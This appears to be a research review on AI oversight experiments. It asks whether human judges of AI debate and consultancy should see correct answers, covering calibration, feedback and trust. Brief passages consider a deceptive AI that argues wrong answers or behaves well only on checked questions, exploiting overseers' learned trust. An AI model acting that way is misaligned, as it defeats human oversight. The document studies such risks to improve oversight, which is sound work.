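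Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that most of the effect in earlier studies came from statistical causes of this kind and from a confidence scale that runs only from 50% to 100%. Even if they are right, confidence that falls too little on hard questions is still misleading, which is a problem for an overseer.

Suppose a judge practises on easy questions until their confidence matches their accuracy, at 88%. They then move to hard questions, where they get 68% right but still report 88% confidence, so they are 20 points overconfident. A developer who trusts the figure will expect 12 wrong verdicts in every 100 and get 32. The judge's Brier score on the hard questions is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

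Most people lower their confidence on harder questions, but by too little. The table applies the sensitivity ratios from the follow-up study to the judge in the example. A ratio of 1 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy.

| How the judge adjusts | Confidence on hard questions | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 88% | 20 points | 0.258 |
| Like the trained group (0.30) | 82% | 14 points | 0.237 |
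| Like the untrained group (0.37) | 81% | 13 points | 0.233 |
| Like the experts (0.60) | 76% | 8 points | 0.224 |
| Fully (1.00) | 68% | 0 | 0.218 |

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also estimated the difficulty at which each group would be neither overconfident nor underconfident. For the untrained group it was a test on which they got about 78% right, for the trained group 63% and for the experts 58%. If $P^{*}$ is this level, $P$ is a group's accuracy on a new test and $s$ is its ratio from the table, then

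$$\text{overconfidence}\approx(1-s)(P^{*}-P)$$

On questions that people get right 60% of the time, this gives 11 points of overconfidence for the untrained group and 2 for the trained group. On questions they get right 80% of the time, the untrained group is underconfident by 1 point and the trained group by 12. Training had shifted good calibration to harder questions, where accuracy is close to the 67% that the trainees scored in their last practice session.

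Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, give a plausible explanation for the effect. People start a task expecting to get, say, 70% of the answers right, and their confidence stays near that figure whatever the questions are like. Practice questions would set that expectation, so judges who have just got 88% right in practice could reasonably expect about the same in the study.

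Warning judges that the new questions are harder would probably help only a little. When Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, told people that a task was virtually impossible, overconfidence fell only modestly. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a research programme that included the follow-up study, also concludes that warnings alone do not reduce overconfidence. In the studies it reviews, asking people to list reasons why their answer might be wrong worked better, although one of the programme's own experiments found no benefit from asking for reasons for and against their answer.

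Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought that full sensitivity to difficulty might take two steps. A person would first notice how sure they felt, then lower their confidence estimate if the question looked like the kind that people get wrong. Both researchers were more sensitive to difficulty than the average expert, but neither had consciously followed these steps or knew how they had managed it.

### What counts as a hard question in a debate

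In debate studies, a question's difficulty depends on the help judges get as well as on the question itself. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident on hard questions, even though practising on easy ones might have been expected to make them overconfident. After reading a debate, they got 88% of the hard questions right, and people are usually underconfident on questions they find that easy. The result therefore provides little evidence about judges who move from 88% accuracy to 68%.

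The effect also complicates comparisons between protocols. Michael and colleagues' judges were less accurate and more overconfident in human consultancies than in human debates. Some of the extra overconfidence is expected from their lower accuracy alone. To find out whether consultancy itself adds overconfidence, researchers would have to compare debates and consultancies in which judges are right equally often.

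Perceptronics reports a similar comparison on another question. Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people to predict elections, sports results and other events of the coming month. They compared people's confidence in these predictions with confidence in earlier answers to factual questions of similar difficulty, and found almost no difference. A previous study had suggested that people were less overconfident about future events than about facts that someone already knew, but its future events were easier to get right.

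People seem to form their confidence in much the same way whether or not anyone yet knows the answer. This is modestly encouraging for oversight research, because a future overseer may lack the answer key that a study always has. However, the predictions did not involve an AI trying to persuade anyone, and their outcomes were known within a month.

### Correcting the judge's figures afterwards

A developer might correct judges' confidence figures afterwards instead of trying to change their habits. If judges are right 88% of the time when they say 80% on practice questions, the developer would read every 80% as 88%. But if those judgments are right only 68% of the time on hard questions, the correction raises a figure that should be lowered, and the error grows from 12 points to 20. Kadane and Fischhoff therefore say that a correction works only in conditions like those in which researchers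 measured the error.

They also prove that if a person's probabilities are consistent, applying a single correction to all of them would make them inconsistent. Suppose a detective thinks four suspects are equally likely to be guilty and gives each 25%. If the correction turned 25% into 20%, the four would add up to only 80%, so 25% has to stay the same. The detective also gives 50% to the guilty person being one of two particular suspects. That must still equal the sum of their two probabilities after the correction, so 50% can't change either. Repeating this with other numbers of suspects shows that no probability can change.

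This argument doesn't apply to a judge choosing between two answers, because an 80%/20% split can become 70%/30% and still add up to 100%. So the main obstacle for debate judges is the difficulty of the questions, and a developer cannot measure accuracy on the hard ones without the correct answers to at least some of them.

### Why practice with feedback can flatter

People learning movement skills can do well while they get feedback and badly once it stops. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed this research in *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning* (1984). They pointed out that performance during practice mixes what people have learned with the immediate help of the feedback, and that only a later test without feedback separates the two. On such tests, people who had received more feedback often did no better than those who had received less, and sometimes did worse.

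Their explanation became known as the guidance hypothesis. Feedback after each attempt guides people towards the right movement, but they may come to rely on it and pay less attention to how the movement feels. When the feedback stops, they can't detect their own errors.

Schmidt and Bjork extended the argument to other kinds of learning in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (1992). In one experiment they describe, people practised a timed arm movement and saw their errors either after every attempt or in summaries of 5, 10 or 15 attempts. The people who saw their errors after every attempt did best during practice but worst two days later, when they were tested without feedback.

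The same thing could happen to a judge's confidence. Suppose that a judge's overconfidence grows by half a point with each question, and that seeing the answer removes a fifth of it. With an answer after every question, overconfidence settles at 2 points, because $0.8\times(2+0.5)=2$. The judge therefore looks well calibrated during the study. Forty questions after the answers stop, the judge is 22 points overconfident, because the answers reduced the overconfidence without changing the habit that produced it. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a drift in debate judges.

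Delaying feedback can also help people remember. In *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning From Multiple-Choice Tests* (2007), Butler, Karpicke and Roediger had people read short passages and take a multiple-choice test on them. On a later test, people remembered more of the answers when feedback had been delayed than when it had been immediate. The researchers thought the delay helped by spacing out people's encounters with the material. In their 2008 study, feedback also doubled the number of low-confidence correct answers that people remembered, so judges who guess correctly can also learn from seeing the answer.

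### Arms, memories and arguments

Judging a debate differs from these tasks in ways that weaken any recommendation about timing. The arm movement was the same on every attempt, and the feedback showed how far off it was. A debate judge gets a new question each time and learns only whether the verdict was right. Judging a debate is also surely a complex skill, and Wulf and Shea argued in 2002 that findings from simple movements often fail to hold for complex skills, where frequent feedback can be useful.

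In the memory experiments, the final test covered the same facts as the feedback. Judges almost never see the same question twice, so they have to learn something more general than the answers, such as how much to trust a debater who avoids a question. Delayed feedback might help by letting judges compare several sessions at once, or hurt because they have forgotten why they believed the loser. The memory experiments don't test either possibility.

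Researchers who want to know what feedback has taught judges should test them after it stops. The few studies of confidence that did so had mixed results. Niu and Harvey found that most of the improvement in inflation forecasts lasted after the feedback ended, while Sieck and Arkes found that revealing 120 answers had little effect on confidence in the test that followed.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff left the longest gap between training and test, three months to a year, and their trained group was still better calibrated than the untrained one. The typical distance between confidence and accuracy, calculated from their calibration scores, was about 7 points for the trained group and 11 for the untrained group. The training summarised people's results without revealing individual answers, so its effect did not depend on having an answer key during the test. But only 16 of the 24 trainees agreed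 to come back, and they may have been the keener ones.

Practice at stating confidence is not enough without feedback. In the two experiments in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, making predictions about one's own memory performance did not significantly reduce bias unless people also received feedback on those predictions. The combination improved both their calibration and their decisions about when to set themselves reminders. Earlier studies had found little evidence that feedback changed such decisions. The improvement is encouraging for oversight, where a judge's confidence should determine whether they ask for another round or pass the question to someone else.

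### Calibration without answers

Kadane and Lichtenstein showed that coherent judges, whose probabilities never contradict one another, should always expect to be well calibrated if they learn every past outcome before making the next judgment. Judges who never learn the outcomes can expect good calibration on interchangeable questions only if they regard the questions as independent.

The reason for the difference is clearest in the gap between accuracy and confidence. Let $p_i$ be the judge's confidence in answer $i$, let $o_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let $d_i=o_i-p_i$. A coherent judge expects each $d_i$ to be zero on average. The spread of the average gap $D$ over $N$ questions is

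$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(d_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{j<i}\mathbb{E}[d_i d_j]$$

The first sum shrinks as the number of questions grows. The second depends on whether the judge could learn anything about one question from a mistake on another. A judge who sees the answers already knows $d_j$ when they state $p_i$ and has adjusted $p_i$ for it, so every term in the second sum is zero. The standard deviation of the gap is then at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, which is 5 points after 100 questions and under 2 points after 1,000. The same reasoning applies separately to the answers at each confidence level.

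A judge who never sees the answers can't make that adjustment. If the judge from the earlier example thinks they are equally likely to get 88% or 68% of the hard questions right, their confidence should be 78%, which will be about 10 points off however many questions they answer. If they saw the answers, they would need about 25 hard questions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true figure.

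Judges who never see answers can therefore be well calibrated only if they know in advance how accurate they will be on a new kind of question. If judges in a study without feedback are 10 points overconfident, that alone doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

Judges would also find it hard to satisfy the independence condition. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration never regard any two events as independent, because being wrong about one suggests they may be wrong about others. If so, judges who aren't told the answers could expect to be calibrated only if they already had no doubts about their calibration. A track record on very similar questions might justify that confidence, but an overseer judging a new AI system on questions nobody can check would not have one.

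The result for judges who do see the answers has limits too. It describes what a coherent person expects, and real judges are often incoherent. Martin and Mandel told people the answer after every question and found no improvement in calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) shows that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated, but treats this as a problem for the theory of coherence, because forecasters who are certain they will be well calibrated have left no room for the possibility that their whole way of judging is wrong.

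Adding more judges does not solve the problem if they all share the same uncertainty. If ten coherent judges each think it equally likely that the AI's arguments will leave them 88% or 68% accurate, they will all report 78% confidence, and averaging their reports will still give 78%. Pooling their verdicts can still raise accuracy, but the developer won't learn from it which of the two figures is true.

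## What revealed answers teach judges about the AI

When a judge accepts an AI consultant's argument for answer B and is then told that the correct answer is A, the judge may learn to spot that kind of argument. They will also learn that this consultant can be wrong. Either lesson could make them more accurate in later sessions, but learning to spot bad arguments would help with any AI, while knowing how often one AI is right helps only with that AI, on questions like those already asked.

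Bayes' rule keeps the two apart. Let $t$ be the judge's trust, the probability they give to the AI being right before they read its argument. Let $L$ be the strength of the argument: how many times likelier the AI would be to produce it if its answer were right than if it were wrong. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{AI right})}{P(\text{AI wrong})}=\frac{t}{1-t}\times L$$

A judge whose trust is 0.80 starts at odds of 4 to 1 that the AI's answer is correct. A weak argument, with $L=\tfrac12$, halves the odds to 2 to 1, so the judge accepts the answer with 67% confidence. A judge whose trust is 0.57 starts at about 4 to 3. The same argument lowers the odds to 2 to 3, so this judge rejects the answer. Both judges give the argument the same weight, so researchers who measure only accuracy can't tell whether revealed answers have changed a judge's trust or their ability to evaluate arguments.

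### Five conversations with an adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied an AI adviser's track record and whether participants found out about it. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were deliberately misleading, and people in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then each discussed five of the questions by text message with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

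The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. In the first experiment, these covered the two questions the participant had got right with the most confidence and the two the participant had got wrong with the most confidence. The adviser agreed with the participant on two of the four and disagreed on the other two. It was right all four times, twice or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant on a question they had been very unsure of, and it was right about half the time. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation.

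A second experiment left out the answers. The third randomly assigned people to see them or not. It also made the last question much harder to get wrong, because participants had already answered it correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often people agreed with the adviser at the end of the last conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Answers shown | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Right twice | Never right |
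|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI conversation, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI conversation, unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI conversation, confident participants | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI conversation, confident participants | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint, confident participants | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint, confident participants | No | 19% | – | 16% |
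| 4, AI conversation, confident participants | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser, confident participants | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who saw the answers followed the adviser with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. People who didn't see them made no such distinction, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance. Even people who saw the answers learned less than they might have. After the adviser had been wrong four times out of four, 61% of the unsure participants still sided with it, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

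There is no sign that seeing the answers taught anyone to judge arguments. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the adviser persuaded people 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. Four answers are very few to learn from, though, and people who know little about a question will find it hard to test an argument. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point against people who were 50% confident and 17 points against people who were 90% confident.

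People who saw no answers resisted some false claims. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. The false claims did not make them trust it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

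The researchers' choice of questions may have made this conclusion harder to reach. Earlier experiments with human advisers, by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung, found that people can learn an adviser's quality without being told the answers, for example by noticing how often the adviser agrees with them. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 20%-accurate one on only 38%. Jones and colleagues removed this clue in their first two experiments. Participants were wrong about exactly half of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with them on half, however accurate it was. A judge with some real knowledge of the subject might therefore learn more without answers than these participants did.

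### Hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the conversation for half the people with a single message giving the adviser's answer and no reasons, to test whether the conversation itself built trust. People who saw the correct answers followed these hints 25% of the time when the adviser had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one. The hints were less persuasive overall than the conversations, but the researchers' main test found no significant difference between the two in how much the record mattered (p = 0.57). The hints contained no arguments, so judges can only have learned how far to trust the adviser. That can explain most of what feedback did in the conversations too. However, the record had a larger effect on the change in confidence, a secondary measure, in conversations than with hints (p = 0.049).

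In the fourth experiment, some of the adults recruited online played the adviser, and everyone making decisions saw the answers. Improving the adviser's record from two right out of four to perfect raised the AI's success from 55% to 90% but hardly changed that of human advisers (45% and 51%). The people playing adviser often argued badly even when they had the right answer. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth, against about 5% for the AI. Their explanations may have lost them the credit that the revealed answers gave them. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people expect past behaviour to predict future behaviour better for a machine than for a person.

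If people adjust their trust in an AI much more readily than their trust in a person, revealed answers may affect trust more when the expert is an AI. This is a reason to be cautious in interpreting the human debates and consultancies run by Michael and colleagues.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) shows how much a judge can gain purely from knowing the AI, using an experiment with no arguments and no solvable task. In it, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had more dots and its confidence in that verdict. They had to say whether the AI was right. The numbers of dots were equal, so looking harder could not help. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence was the only clue to when.

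For one group of people, the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. For a second group it was overconfident, for a third it was underconfident, and for a fourth it was right more often when it reported low confidence. After each judgment, everyone saw whether they had been correct.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
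| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

These gains are much larger than any from the calibration training described earlier, and none of them came from understanding the dots better. An overseer who had learned to interpret one AI's confidence this way would lose most of the gain with another AI whose confidence meant something different.

Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with two quantities, a baseline trust $b$ and a sensitivity to the AI's confidence $w$. If the AI states confidence $c$, the participant's estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right follows

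$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

When the AI's stated confidence is 50%, the last term is zero and only $b$ matters. At the start, $b$ was about 0.6, so people took a stated 50% to mean a chance of about 65%. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, $b$ had dropped to −1.9, and they took the same 50% to mean about 13%. People given the reversed signal needed a negative $w$, and 44% of them failed to learn the task, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The study had no group without feedback, and its researchers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent.

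### How far four errors should move a judge

A Beta distribution gives a standard to compare these judges with. It describes a person's uncertainty about a success rate, and Beta(8, 2) amounts to having seen the AI be right eight times and wrong twice. The mean is $8/10=0.80$. If the judge then sees $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, trust becomes

$$t=\frac{8+c}{10+c+f}$$

Four revealed errors turn Beta(8, 2) into Beta(8, 6), with a mean of $8/14=0.57$. Four revealed successes would have given a mean of 0.86. A judge who sees no answers, and can't check the AI any other way, stays at 0.80 in both cases. Jones and colleagues found this pattern, though not these exact numbers.

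Trust of 0.57 is still above 0.5, so a judge with no opinion about the next question should keep following the AI. Trust would fall below 0.5 only after seven errors in a row. The 61% who sided with an adviser that had been wrong all four times may therefore have been more reasonable than they seem.

That defence assumes the AI has some fixed chance of being right and makes honest mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge allows a 5% chance that the AI always argues for the wrong answer, and otherwise expects it to be right 80% of the time. An honest AI would make four errors in a row with probability $0.2^4=0.0016$, while a deceptive one would be certain to. After four errors in a row, the judge should therefore be 97% sure of deception and, on a two-choice question, pick whichever answer the AI argues against. Participants in the first experiment showed little sign of reasoning like this.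 When asked whether the adviser's wrong statements came from error or from an instruction to mislead, they rated the two explanations almost equally likely, even after four wrong answers.

People also adjust their trust less than the formula recommends. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 trials, the participant learned whether the AI had been right and reported how often they expected it to be right in future. These expectations changed about half as much as they would under a Beta calculation like the one above (a slope of 0.49). At that rate, four errors would lower a judge's trust from 0.80 to 0.69 instead of 0.57.

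The average includes the 67% of trials on which the reported belief did not change. When it did change, it moved almost as far as the formula implies (0.95), although that figure excludes the trials with no change. An unchanged report may only mean that someone didn't bother to move a slider for a small change of mind. But the people who never moved it ended about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, while the others ended about 21 points away, after starting at nearly the same distance. Biswas and colleagues also found that people were more likely to revise a belief when the feedback surprised them. A judge who sees only a couple of dozen answers may revise their trust on just a handful of them.

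### When the AI's reliability changes

Trust learned from revealed answers can be accurate for those questions but too high for the next set, if the AI is less reliable there. Suppose the judge who starts at Beta(8, 2) practises on 40 easy questions, of which the AI gets 38 right. Their trust is now $46/50=0.92$. If they then move to hard questions, which the AI gets right 60% of the time, and see no more answers, their trust stays at 0.92, which is 32 percentage points too high. With that much trust, they should reject the AI's answer only if its argument is more than 11 times as likely to come from an AI that is wrong as from one that is right.

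Revealing answers on the hard questions would correct this, but slowly. The judge would need about 110 of them on average to bring trust down to 0.70. A judge who had skipped the practice, and whose trust was still Beta(8, 2), would need about ten. Although the practice answers were all true, they made the judge about ten times slower to notice a change.

Jones and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their third experiment. On the fifth question, an adviser argued for a false answer to people who knew the correct one. When the adviser had been right on the first four questions, 67% of people who had seen the answers to those questions gave up their correct belief, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. When it had been wrong on all four, seeing the answers protected people, and 21% gave way, compared with 48%. Averaged over the good and bad records, people who saw the answers were misled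 44% of the time and people who didn't, 43%. Feedback therefore helped on the last question when the adviser kept behaving as it had before, and did about as much harm when it didn't. An AI that behaved well on checked questions and lied on the rest would produce the harmful pattern.

Judges' trust can also become too high or too low when the AI has not changed. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. For each case, the doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, made a final choice and learned the correct diagnosis. Then they rated their trust in the AI out of ten. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong and differed from their own, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI's diagnosis was right and differed from their own, they did not switch 68% of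 the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers assigned the remedies at random but not trust, so doctors who trusted the AI may have differed in other ways. When trust was high, the remedy was to show reasons why the AI might be wrong, and when trust was low, to show reasons in its favour. This reduced both errors. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance in a test with science questions. Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask for a trust rating after every problem, because they could not predict trust well from behaviour alone. The remedies need no answer key, so a developer could use them on questions that nobody can check.

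### The base rate is the experimenter's choice

How much a judge gains by learning to trust the AI depends on how often the AI is right, which the researchers control in a study. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 online workers that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each worker got four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI had answered exactly three of each worker's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The workers made their own guess, questioned the AI for as long as they liked and then gave a final answer.

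Judges' accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71. Accepting the AI's direct answer every time would have scored 0.75 (p = 0.007 for the difference). In 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong, the judge still reached the right one. In 40 of these 72 cases, the judge had caught the AI contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies, and in 20 the AI had changed its answer. The overall accuracy implies that judges also rejected a correct answer about 100 times.

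If the researchers had revealed every answer, judges would have seen that overruling the AI was a mistake more often than not, and might sensibly have stopped doing it. Accuracy would then have risen towards 0.75, while the number of AI errors they caught would have fallen towards zero. A paper that reported only accuracy would have presented this change as better oversight.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the good results of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants saw the answer after every question and beat both the model and people working alone. When Recchia's team reanalysed the data, they found that participants were less likely to get the MMLU exam questions right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. This would fit a simple rule of answering the question yourself if you know it and otherwise accepting what the AI says. The rule works only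 as long as people know things that the AI doesn't.

High trust can also distort how judges read evidence, an effect that the formula at the start of this section leaves out. In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and their final accuracies were 73% to 74%. Ten people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer also got 73%. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect. A judge who expects the AI to be right may count every confirmed detail in its favour without looking for details that would refute its answer.

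In standard consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so judges gain nothing on average by always deferring to it. But Khan and colleagues chose the consultant's side at random for every session and did not balance right and wrong consultants for each judge.

There is a good reason to leave the split to chance. If a judge knew that exactly 6 of 12 consultants were lying, and had seen 6 exposed after nine sessions, they could accept the last three without reading a word. With an independent draw each time, the chance is 50% in every session whatever came before. The price is an uneven mix. Each judge had about 23 consultancies, and one who happened to get 14 truthful consultants and agreed with all of them would score 61% without any skill. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by calculating each judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants and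 taking the average:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\left(\text{accuracy with right consultants}+\text{accuracy with wrong consultants}\right)$$

After the correction, a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%. The correction fixes the score, but it could not undo what a judge had learned from seeing consultants who happened to be right more often than not. A judge who saw that 14 of 23 consultants were right might come to trust the next one too much. These judges saw no answers after training, so they had no such run to learn from.

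Recchia and colleagues avoided an even split because a study in which the AI is wrong half the time can't show how overseers are affected by believing that the AI is competent. Overseers will usually believe this, probably with good reason.

### Is learning whom to trust part of the job?

Supporters of showing the answers can accept all this and say it describes good oversight. People judge doctors, mechanics and employees largely by their records. A judge who ignores the AI's record throws away evidence, and the workers in the first study by Recchia and colleagues lost four points of accuracy by trusting their own objections too much. Feedback also cut the share of people misled by an adviser that was always wrong from 48% to 21%.

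But an overseer who always defers to the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI and catches none of its mistakes. The judges in that study were less accurate than the AI, but they avoided 72 errors while making about 100 wrong objections. If an overseer can send a disputed answer for a second look, a wrong objection takes some time, while an error that gets through may do much more harm. On these numbers, the judges did better than they would have by always deferring if letting an error through is at least 1.4 times as bad as objecting to a correct answer. In medicine or security, letting an error through could be far worse than that.

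Knowing the AI's record still helps such an overseer decide how strong an objection has to be. But judges don't need a hundred revealed answers to learn it. A developer that has checked a sample of the AI's work can tell them that the AI was right on 75% of questions of this kind, and warn them when the questions change. That figure would come from more cases than one person can see, and it would not depend on a lucky run or on whether the judge revised a belief. People may still not use it well. The workers who heard "most of the time" did not use that information well, although they weren't given a number.

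The case for revealing answers one at a time must therefore be that it makes people better at telling a sound argument from a persuasive false one. Jones and colleagues found no such improvement after four answers, and Li and Steyvers gave people no arguments to judge. Michael and colleagues revealed far more answers but had no comparison group that didn't see them. To find an effect on judgment, researchers would have to vary the feedback while keeping the judges' knowledge of the AI's record the same.

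## How much feedback will real overseers get?

The case for withholding answers assumes that future overseers of AI won't have them. That will be true for some of the work AI systems do, but not for a good deal more of it. Overseers who could never have answered a question themselves may still find out in some other way whether the AI got it right. How soon and how often they find out varies widely between kinds of work, so this section covers five kinds separately.

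### From instant answers to none

A computer can check some work completely, even work that no person has managed to produce. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. A program can confirm this in moments by multiplying out the formulas, so the answer key is perfect even though the AI is ahead of people. But the check covers only what someone has specified. A program can pass every test and still do something its user didn't want, and a person has to judge that part.

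For other work, the outcome comes late. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts from political and economic experts, and it took about fifteen years to show that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A forecaster who waits that long for results will get feedback only two or three times in a career.

An employer can also mix test items with known answers into real work and tell people how they did on those. Airports do this with X-ray images of luggage.

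Sometimes an outcome exists only for work that somebody accepted. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have.

Finally, overseers may never get feedback on some questions. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, as a precaution in case the models have a welfare of their own. The company said it was highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. An AI could argue well that they do or that they don't, and an overseer would not learn from any later event which argument was right.

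The feedback available can vary within one job. If an AI designs a drug, software can immediately check that the molecule is chemically possible, but a trial shows only years later whether the drug works. Nobody learns what the rejected molecules would have done. Whether the benefit justifies the side effects is a matter of values.

### When experience makes judgment trustworthy

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

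They settled on two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with a particular outcome, whether or not the expert can name them. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They couldn't at first explain how, but researchers identified the signs by questioning them about particular cases, and several of the signs were new to the medical literature. People who pick stocks fail the first condition. If public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so stock pickers have no reliable cues to learn.

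Quick, clear feedback can also teach the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein cite an example from Robin Hogarth, who called such situations "wicked". An early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them.

The table applies the two conditions to the five kinds of work.

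| Kind of work | Example | Regular cues | Chance to learn them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine checks it | AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Only if bad work looks different to a person | Excellent |
| The outcome comes late | Long-term political forecasts | Almost none in politics, perhaps more elsewhere | Poor |
| Test items sit among the real ones | Luggage screening | Yes, if test items resemble real ones | Good, for errors like the planted ones |
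| Only accepted work has an outcome | Bank loans | Weak | One-sided |
| Nothing ever settles it | The moral status of AI models | Nobody can tell | None |

The column on cues matters as much as the one on feedback. In a debate, cues include a claim the opponent fails to refute or a question a debater avoids. If a stronger AI's false arguments look exactly like its true ones, these cues disappear, and a judge could be shown many correct answers without improving.

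Kahneman and Klein also warn about fractionated expertise, in which people with real skill at one task mistake it for skill at another. A financial analyst may get plenty of good feedback on short-term judgments but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones, and carry the confidence earned on the first kind over to the second. An overseer in the drug example might become very good at spotting an AI's chemical mistakes and then trust their intuitions about its predictions for patients too. Their confidence wouldn't reveal the problem, because Kahneman and Klein found no sign that people can use to tell their skilled intuitions from their guesses.

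So feedback on part of a job has its own risk. It is still much better than no feedback, which is the situation assumed in the case for withholding answers, and researchers have measured its effects in work with planted test items.

### Guns that aren't in the bag

Overseers of a mostly reliable AI will be looking for rare errors, much as airport security officers look for weapons when nearly every bag is harmless. People miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory result, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of the targets to missing 30%. Officers also get lopsided feedback, because they can open a suspicious bag to check it, but if they let a knife through, they will probably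 never find out.

Many countries therefore require threat image projection, which uses software to paste stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of real passengers' bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages officers see. Officers who don't respond in time see that they missed a projected image. Those who respond see either that they found it or that there was no projection, in which case they have to search the real bag. Under European rules, officers who find too few of the pasted items have to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

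Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle on students who looked for a rare letter among similar ones. In the first of four experiments, the students searched 250 screens without feedback, and one in ten of these screens contained the letter. Adding 50 screens with immediate feedback made the students better at finding the letter on the other 250. It made no difference whether the extra screens came in one block or were scattered through the task.

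In the last experiment, 81 students looked for either of two letters, and the researchers planted one four times as often as the other. Students found 68.7% of the targets on the real screens when no letters were planted and 74.4% when they were. Most of the gain was for the letter planted more often, which rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could easily have been chance.

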